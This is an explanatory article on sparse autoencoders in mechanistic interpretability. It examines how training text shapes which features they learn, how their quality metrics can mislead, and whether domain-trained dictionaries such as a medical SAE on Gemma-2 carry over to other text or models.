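# Do sparse autoencoders trained on one domain transfer to other domains and to larger models?

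## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does training it on one domain mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to find out what the larger network represents. It rewrites the long list of numbers that the model holds at some point in its processing as a few active items from a large catalogue. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or an infectious disease. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks from their internal parts. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the work on language models began with small ones in late 2023, and by 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

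The features an SAE learns depend on the text it is trained on. The best-known public SAEs are trained on broad web text, but some researchers train theirs on a single field, such as medicine. Such an SAE may describe medical text better. Whether it is also useful on other text or in another model is a separate question, which matters in practice because training an SAE costs money and interpreting its thousands of features takes work.

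### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer reads from a running vector and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The numbers in it are the model's activations at that layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

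These numbers need not have individual meanings. Elhage and colleagues point out that you could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. The neurons inside a layer do have fixed axes, but they are little easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

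The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well because only a few features are present at any moment, but it can make a feature very hard to find by inspecting neurons one by one. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and found only one neuron, with one such example. Their SAE, on the same model, produced a unit for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which that unit was active.

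### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, with $n$ entries, into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}$ with $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns $\mathbf{f}$ back into an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}$$

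Each of the $M$ units is a latent. A latent has a direction for detecting its pattern (a row of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$) and a direction for writing the pattern back (a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$), and the full set of latents is the dictionary. The word "feature" is best kept for the property that the model itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over many activations:

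$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more latents become active, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly without revealing any structure in it.

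The common variants differ mainly in the function $\sigma$, which decides which latents stay on:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, and normally goes with an L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' activations), which also shrinks latents that ought to be strongly active.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that it needs no penalty.
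- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own threshold, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it unchanged.

In a toy example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents: "drug name", which writes along (1, 0); "number", along (0, 1); and "dose of a drug", along (0.6, 0.8). The encoder detects along the same directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation (1.9, 2.4), the encoder's raw values are 1.9 for "drug name", 2.4 for "number" and 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.06 for "dose of a drug". A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only "dose of a drug" and reconstructs the activation as 3.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.84, 2.45). The squared error is 0.0064, compared with a squared length of 9.37 for the original activation.

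A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 2.5 gives the same result. A ReLU SAE keeps all three latents and overshoots badly, to (3.74, 4.85). Lowering its encoder biases by 2.5 would switch off the two unwanted latents but also reduce "dose" to 0.56, when it should be about 3. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the separate threshold to switch off unwanted latents without shrinking the others.

The "drug name" and "number" latents together could have rebuilt the vector with no error. But if the penalty is 0.1 for each active latent, using both gives a loss of 0.2, while using "dose" alone gives 0.1064. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder toward the single, more specific latent.

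If the same dictionary receives the activation (2, −1) from a kind of text it was not trained on, the raw values are 2, −1 and 0.4. TopK has to keep something, so it keeps "drug name", reconstructs (2, 0), and misses a fifth of the squared length. A reader would see a drug name where there may be none. The JumpReLU version activates no features. Both kinds of failure can occur when a dictionary is used outside its training domain.

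### Splitting and absorption

The preference for specific latents appears in real dictionaries as feature splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrower latents, typically as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same model. The smallest had one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) and the next had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The largest had many more. The pieces are still recognisable, so splitting need not be a defect.

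*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a case of feature absorption in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One latent looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, but it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead and also carries the "starts with S" direction. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of two.

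Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. So a latent's label can be right for most tokens but wrong for a scattered few. Which tokens are exceptions presumably depends on which features tended to occur together in the training text.

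### Three scores and what they can hide

Three measurements recur throughout this literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction accounts for. It is 0 for an SAE that does no better than always answering with the average activation, and 1 for a perfect one:

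$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

Loss recovered measures the damage to the language model itself. One runs the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and records its cross-entropy (CE), the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The scale runs from the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros, which scores 0, to no damage, which scores 1:

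$$\text{LR} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}$$

Explained variance can be misleadingly high when one direction dominates the total. In many models, a handful of enormous values, called massive activations, put most of the variance along a single line, which any SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that line. If the line holds a share $w$ of the variance, the total explained variance understates the error outside it by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$. Gemma-2-2B is one of their mildest cases, with $w = 0.78$, and the factor is still about 4.6.

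A good reconstruction can also come from the wrong latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. On real language models, SAEs whose directions or firing patterns were kept at or near random values explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for normally trained SAEs. These results are probably the best reason not to treat explained variance as a measure of how many features an SAE has found.

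The formula also varies between papers. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance, which raises the score whenever the average activation is far from zero. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), a study of SAEs for medical text, uses the variance of the error as the numerator, so a constant offset in the reconstruction doesn't lower the score. That could matter on new text, where the average activation may well have shifted.

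Loss recovered also overstates an SAE's quality because it compares the SAE with zeroing the residual stream, which damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros, and 2.2 with the SAE. The score is 98%, even though an increase of 0.2 is large for a language model. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, treats the balance of sparsity and fidelity as a necessary but not sufficient check.

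L0 counts active latents whether or not they mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly without being interpretable. L0 is fixed in advance in a TopK SAE, so it can't be used to detect unfamiliar text, but it can change in a JumpReLU SAE. When *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256 active latents, the count fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings, and reconstruction tended to get worse as the count fell. Although this experiment used noise rather than text from another domain, it is a good reason to compare explained variance only between SAEs with similar L0 on the text being tested.

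All three scores are averages over a body of text, usually text that resembles the training data. *Llama Scope*, for instance, used 50 million held-out tokens from the same source as its training text. Such a score doesn't measure how well the autoencoder works on any other domain.

### What counts as a domain

To train an SAE on one domain, researchers run a language model over text from that domain, collect the activations, and fit the SAE to them. The language model's weights don't change. O'Neill and colleagues used about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, while Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their SAE on GPT-4.

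A domain can be a subject, such as medicine, or a language, such as Arabic. In the 4,096-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, at least four latents fire on Arabic and related scripts, whereas an SAE trained only on Arabic could use its whole dictionary for that language. Some domains are much narrower. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) compares SAEs trained on web text with SAEs trained on a single task, in which the model must predict which of two names in a sentence comes next.

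"Domain" can also mean the format of the training text, which is easy to confuse with the type of model. A "chat SAE", for example, could mean an SAE for a chat model or one trained on chat or instruction data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of the Qwen3 models, but they were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) describes the reverse, SAEs trained on instruction data for Pythia models that never had instruction tuning.

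"Domain" can also refer more broadly to a type of data, such as images or proteins. *InterPLM* (2024) trains SAEs on a protein language model, which reads sequences of amino acids, and evaluates them with the same metrics, L0 and loss recovered. Different types of data usually come with different underlying models, so changing the domain in this sense usually means changing the model too.

A general SAE is one trained on broad web text, which is itself a domain. *Llama Scope* used SlimPajama, a public web corpus. Gemma Scope's training text is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much medical or Arabic text it contained.

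### What can change, and what people reuse

The mildest change is new text with the same model. The dictionary can still process the model's activations, but it may not have latents for what the new text brings up. A new task is a different kind of change, since the text may stay the same while the use of the dictionary changes. A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations must now supply, say, a detector for harmful requests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) draws a similar line between covariate shift, where the inputs change, and semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. The training loss doesn't guarantee transfer in either case. It measures reconstruction on the training text, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this gives no explicit guarantee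 about how latents behave elsewhere.

The model may also change. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, normally leaves the length of the residual stream unchanged, so the old SAE will still run, but one has to test whether its latents still mean the same things. The old SAE usually can't run on a larger model at all, because the residual stream is longer. It has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, and an encoder built for 2,048 numbers cannot accept 4,096. Even if the lengths matched, the latents might not keep their meanings, because the coordinates are arbitrary and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share them. Transferring a dictionary between models therefore requires a stitch, which is a learned linear map (plus a constant) from one model's residual stream to the other's.

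Claims that "SAEs transfer" often conflate method reuse with dictionary reuse. Method reuse means training a new SAE in the same way in a new setting. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies one TopK recipe to seven Qwen models of different sizes, training new SAEs for every layer of each. Dictionary reuse means applying an existing SAE in a new setting. For example, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) takes SAEs trained on one image dataset and evaluates them on another without retraining, in both directions.

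Method reuse requires training a new autoencoder and interpreting its latents from scratch, because latent 1,085 in one dictionary is unrelated to latent 1,085 in the next. Dictionary reuse would avoid both steps, provided that the old labels still hold in the new setting.

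## Why does the training text decide which features are found?

An SAE is useful in a new setting only if it has latents for the features that matter there. Researchers fix the number of latents before training, and that number is probably well below the number of features in the model, so many features get no latent of their own. Training lowers a loss averaged over the training text. Leaving out a feature that rarely occurs in that text adds little to the average, so a rare feature is less likely to get a latent.

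### What a latent saves

Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $s$ to the activation whenever it is present, in a direction at right angles to every other feature, and that it is present on a fraction $p$ of the training tokens. Without a latent for it, the SAE makes an extra squared error of $s^2$ on each of those tokens. A dedicated latent removes the error but incurs the sparsity penalty. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent, the average saving per token is

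$$\Delta = p\,(s^2 - \lambda)$$

When $s^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, the saving is roughly the feature's frequency times its squared size. The saving is positive however rare the feature is, so rare features go without a latent only because the number of latents is limited. The $M$ latents are best assigned to the $M$ features with the largest savings, and the cut-off is the smallest of those savings.

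Take a medical feature of size 5 that occurs once per million tokens of web text but once per 2,000 tokens of medical text, and a programming feature of the same size that occurs once per 10,000 web tokens and never in the medical text. Ignoring the penalty, the savings per token are:

| Feature | SAE trained on web text | SAE trained on medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 25 / 1,000,000 = 0.000025 | 25 / 2,000 = 0.0125 |
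| Programming | 25 / 10,000 = 0.0025 | 0 |

If the cut-off is 0.0001 for both SAEs, the web SAE learns only the programming feature and the medical SAE learns only the medical one. Widening the web SAE would lower its cut-off, so it might eventually learn the medical feature too. But widening the medical SAE would never make it learn the programming feature, because a latent for that feature would not reduce the training loss.

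How large a share of the training text contains a feature matters more here than how many times the feature occurs. The medical feature would occur 40,000 times in 40 billion web tokens, the number Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, and 25,000 times in 50 million medical tokens, as in O'Neill and colleagues' study. The SAE trained on web text would still leave the feature out, despite having more examples of it. Training also needs enough examples to find a feature at all, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that recovering the same features reliably takes more data than good reconstruction does.

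A modest change in the training mixture could be enough for a medical feature to be found. A feature of size 5 must occur four times per million tokens to reach the cut-off, and it would do so in a corpus with 0.8% medical text. But other medical features would also become more common, and competition among them would raise the cut-off.

### What the simple version leaves out

Features overlap, so if existing latents already reconstruct part of a feature, a new latent for it reduces the error only on the rest. A dictionary can therefore carry information about a concept without having a single latent for it. For example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs, but *A Geometric View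 for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* notes that different combinations don't necessarily pick out different sets of inputs.

Which features occur together can matter as much as how often each one occurs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty. Under one of these conditions, a dictionary can leave out a feature if that feature varies widely while each existing latent is off. A "labrador" feature fails this condition when the dictionary has a "dog" latent, because labradors appear only where dogs do. The optimal dictionary then mixes some of the "labrador" direction into "dog", even if the two directions are at right angles. So a rare feature can change the meaning of a common latent without getting its own latent.

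Finally, training may not find the best allocation. Korznikov and colleagues compared four types of SAE on the same artificial data and found that they recovered very different shares of the true directions. The savings formula can't explain this difference, because it predicts only which features an ideal dictionary would contain. For actual training, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, gives the rougher rule that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss.

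### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for the frequency argument. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had the model explain what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept.

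Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest SAE. They looked at only five latents on one token, so they may have missed some. Still, 60% seems low for such a large SAE and a subject that isn't obscure.

They then compared how often a concept appeared in the text with whether it had a latent, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely usually did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. In all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once on a sample of 10 million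 tokens). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

By this rule, an SAE would need roughly a million live latents to find the medical feature in the example if it were trained on web text, and roughly 2,000 if it were trained on medical text. The rule comes from single words in broad text and from one model, so applying it to medical text is an extrapolation, but it gives an idea of how many fewer latents an SAE can need when it is trained on the feature's own domain.

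Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in the model's mattered, because the SAEs' text closely resembled the text Anthropic had used to train the model. Perhaps the model represents rare concepts more weakly, which would lower $s$ as well as $p$. Separating the two effects requires keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text.

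Dorrell's experiment comes closer to this because it keeps the model and the SAE fixed and changes only the text they run on. He took an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a web corpus, at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and looked for pairs of latents in which one fires only while the other is active. One of his conditions for an optimal dictionary rules out such pairs. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, he found none on OpenWebText or English Wikipedia. He did find such pairs on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

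A latent for French loan words rarely fires on web text but fires widely on French Wikipedia, including whenever a latent for words like "as" fires. Another latent fires on islands and beaches in web text, but in code it fires inside nested indentation, always together with a latent for spacing. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* offers a possible explanation. A latent can separate a concept perfectly on one body of data while its active region also covers large areas where that data has no points, and new text can fall in those areas.

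Dorrell also found that the reconstruction errors on code contain structure that an optimal dictionary for code would have captured. These tests show that the web dictionary differs from the one that ideal training on code or French would produce, but they don't measure how much worse it is for a particular use. A dictionary could also meet the conditions they check without being optimal.

### What is in the error

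If frequency decides which features get latents, the features below the cut-off should end up in the reconstruction error. Researchers call this error dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model an SAE with $m$ latents as having learned the $m$ most common features, and divide its error into three parts:

$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \;\text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$$

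Here $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions, and the introduced part is the error the SAE makes on features it did learn.

Nobody can observe these parts separately in a real model. Engels and colleagues instead fitted the linear map that best predicts the error from the activation:

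$$\mathbf{B}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{B}} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}\|_2^2$$

They call $\mathbf{B}^*\mathbf{x}$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. The reasoning is that if the absent features mostly lie in directions of their own, a linear map can pick them out of the activation. It should do worse on errors that come from the SAE's own thresholds, which are nonlinear. The share of the activation's variance that neither the SAE nor the linear map explains is

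$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(\mathbf{x},\; \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{B}^*\mathbf{x})$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for.

They ran this on public SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a broad text collection, and testing the fit on 97,000 held-out activations. The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, less for wider SAEs. A separate linear probe predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. We would also expect this second result if the error were a sum of features missing from the SAE. If those features are at right angles and feature $i$ always has size $s_i$ when present, the vector $\sum_i s_i\mathbf{y}_i$ predicts the squared length exactly, because its dot product with the error is $\sum_i s_i^2$ over the features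 present.

Increasing the SAE's width reduced the linear error. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers at a fixed L0, but fell somewhat in other layers. The nonlinear error also looks less like a collection of features that don't yet have latents, although the differences were modest when Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear error left about 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Improving the encoder while keeping the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

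The link between linear error and absent features is still an inference. To test it, the researchers used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, hid some latents, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. But a similar test with random vectors in place of real latents did not work as expected, so the method depends on how features are arranged in the model.

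The split implies that training on better-chosen text should mainly reduce the error due to absent features. There is less reason to expect it to reduce the error that the autoencoder itself introduces. O'Neill and colleagues later applied the same split to medical text.

### When one feature takes many latents

So far each feature has needed only one latent, but some features are families of values that vary continuously or form a cycle, such as years or days of the week. A model may represent such a family as a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. If the manifold is a circle, a few latents can reconstruct it roughly. Adding more latents, each covering a shorter arc, reconstructs it slightly better with fewer active at once. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by adding latents for a manifold that is common in the training text instead of adding one for a rare feature.

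Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out when this becomes a problem. They write the total loss as

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents for feature $i$ and $L_i$ is the loss that remains on that feature. If every feature is discrete and of equal size, one latent each is enough, and $N$ latents go to the $N$ most common features. For manifolds, they assume that the loss falls gradually, as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

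If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents cover about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents covered 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold.

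Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether real SAEs behave this way. On hollow artificial spheres, the loss kept falling slowly past 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could vary in strength, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension. They consider this case more realistic, and this result is probably the best argument against the pessimistic scenario.

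Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They measured how firing frequency falls across the latents of a few Gemma Scope SAEs, found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the same numbers would make $\alpha$ negative, which favours the benign case. Either way, latent frequencies aren't the same as feature frequencies, because of splitting and absorption.

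The geometry of the dictionaries is also inconclusive. If many latents crowded onto one manifold, their directions should be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a near-duplicate in some Gemma Scope SAEs, and in the one SAE they inspected, the duplicates were dead. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs do tile manifolds, such as years and days of the week, with groups of narrow latents. It is still unclear how many latents this tiling takes away from rare features.

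### Would a large enough general SAE be sufficient?

Domain training might be only a stopgap if a large enough general SAE would eventually learn every medical latent. Web text contains some medicine, and larger dictionaries learn rarer features. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger SAEs that had no counterpart in the smallest.

However, the SAE size and compute needed rise quickly as concepts get rarer. "Scaling Monosemanticity" estimates that an SAE would need about a billion live latents to find a concept mentioned once per billion tokens. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations per token, the encoder and decoder of such an SAE would hold about 4.6 trillion weights, while the whole model has a few billion. If the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents, as the paper suggests, compute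 grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

These figures assume that extra latents stay alive. In those runs, the share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE therefore had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. Better training methods may fix this.

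A harder problem is that the additional latents may not represent missing concepts. As the SAEs that gained earthquake latents grew, they also went from one San Francisco latent to two and then to eleven. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs may learn narrower, composed concepts to improve sparsity, as well as concepts that smaller ones lack. Dorrell explains that this has no natural stopping point under an L1 penalty, because one latent aimed directly at a data point incurs a smaller penalty than two that reconstruct it together. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary could have a separate latent for every data point, and the extra latents would include many more versions of common features.

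Domain-trained SAEs can split features too, and they may run out of useful features to learn at a smaller dictionary size. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that larger dictionaries kept improving reconstruction on COCO, a varied set of photographs, but not on CUB, a set of bird photographs, where the largest dictionary seemed to overfit. The difference could be due to the number of images as well as the narrow subject.

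A large enough SAE trained on web text would probably learn every discrete feature that occurs in the text, since each one reduces the training loss at least slightly. SAEs of the sizes trained so far seem unlikely to do so. One with 34 million latents had no identifiable latent for about 40% of the London boroughs, and specialist medical concepts are presumably rarer in web text than many of those boroughs. Training on medical text makes such concepts common enough for a much smaller dictionary to learn, but that dictionary won't include features that don't occur in medical text.

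## What is gained by training on a single domain?

SAEs trained on web text may lack latents for rare features because other features are more common there. If so, an SAE of the same size should describe a specialist text better after training on it. Two studies tested this, and both found gains on the domain used for training. O'Neill and colleagues trained new SAEs on medical questions and answers. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, further trained general SAEs on physics text, toxic text or text resembling short biographies. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the subject of the text and how much from its format.

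### An SAE for medical questions

O'Neill and colleagues combined six public datasets into about 195,000 questions with answers. About 183,000 of these come from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the "medical text" comes mostly from one kind of exam. They joined each question, its answer options, the correct answer and any explanation into one string with a uniform layout, which gave about 50 million tokens.

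They then ran Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B over this text and trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20, using 49 million tokens for each. On the 2B model, they trained SAEs with $2^{14}$ and $2^{16}$ latents (about 16,000 and 66,000) and a target L0 of 20. On the 9B model, they trained SAEs of seven widths, from $2^{14}$ to $2^{20}$ latents (about a million), and raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the width grew.

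Every SAE was new, so the similar gains on the two models are evidence of method reuse, not dictionary reuse.

At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. From a baseline of 0.70, for example, a gain in percentage points would give 0.85–0.90, while a relative increase would give about 0.81–0.84. Loss recovered was also consistently higher, although the paper shows this only as curves. Neither group of SAEs noticeably shrank its reconstructions, so shrinkage doesn't explain the difference.

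To find out what the latents respond to, they had GPT-4o mini write an explanation of each latent from 40 examples. A language model then used the explanation to predict which other passages would activate the latent. The F1 score combines the share of activating passages that it caught with the share of its positive predictions that were right, and 1 is perfect. These are some of the latents they list:

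| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | "Used" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | "Get" and its variations | 0.99 |
| Negation or lack of association | 0.97 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | "A" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

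The medical latents are clearly more specific to medicine, but they don't score higher. The ten in the full list average 0.95, and so do the nine from Gemma Scope. A high score also doesn't mean a latent represents a clinical concept. One medical latent, labeled "lapse", scores 0.97 and fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, so it seems to detect a piece of a word. The paper gives no rule for choosing the examples, so we can't tell from the lists how common medical latents are in either dictionary.

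O'Neill and colleagues also compare F1 scores across larger samples of up to 1,000 latents per SAE, and conclude that the medical latents are easier to interpret. However, the medical SAE has 65,000 latents and the Gemma Scope SAE has 32,000, so the two differ in width as well as training text. Such scores also depend on how researchers produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the evaluation text, the sample of examples, the explaining model and the wording of the explanations, and concluded that pipeline choices dominate the variation in scores.

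The paper also claims, in its discussion section, that the medical SAEs allow better steering (changing a model's behaviour by turning latents up or down), but it reports no steering experiment.

### Is the gain due to the subject or the format?

All the comparisons, including those in the appendices, use medical text. The paper doesn't describe a held-out split, and training used 49 million of roughly 50 million tokens, so the test text was probably also used in training. Training made only one pass over the data, which limits memorisation, but the gain on new medical questions could still be smaller than the reported one.

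The bigger problem is that every training example for the medical SAEs used this question format, while Gemma Scope was not trained on it. O'Neill and colleagues chose a uniform layout so that the SAE would need fewer latents for the structure of the text, but a few structural latents can still account for a lot of the variance.

With 50 million tokens in 195,000 examples, the average example is about 256 tokens long. A marker that appears once per example, such as the label before the correct answer, therefore occurs about once per 256 tokens. If its feature has size 5, a latent for it reduces the squared error per token by an average of $25/256$, or about 0.098. This is about eight times the reduction of 0.0125 for the medical feature in the earlier example, which had the same size but occurred once per 2,000 tokens.

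A control could separate the two effects. Researchers would train three SAEs with the same recipe on the same number of tokens: one on medical questions, one on non-medical questions in the same layout, and one on web text. They would then test all three on held-out medical questions at a similar L0. The total gain splits into two parts:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{med}} - \text{EV}_{\text{web}} = \underbrace{(\text{EV}_{\text{med}} - \text{EV}_{\text{other}})}_{\text{subject}} + \underbrace{(\text{EV}_{\text{other}} - \text{EV}_{\text{web}})}_{\text{format}}$$

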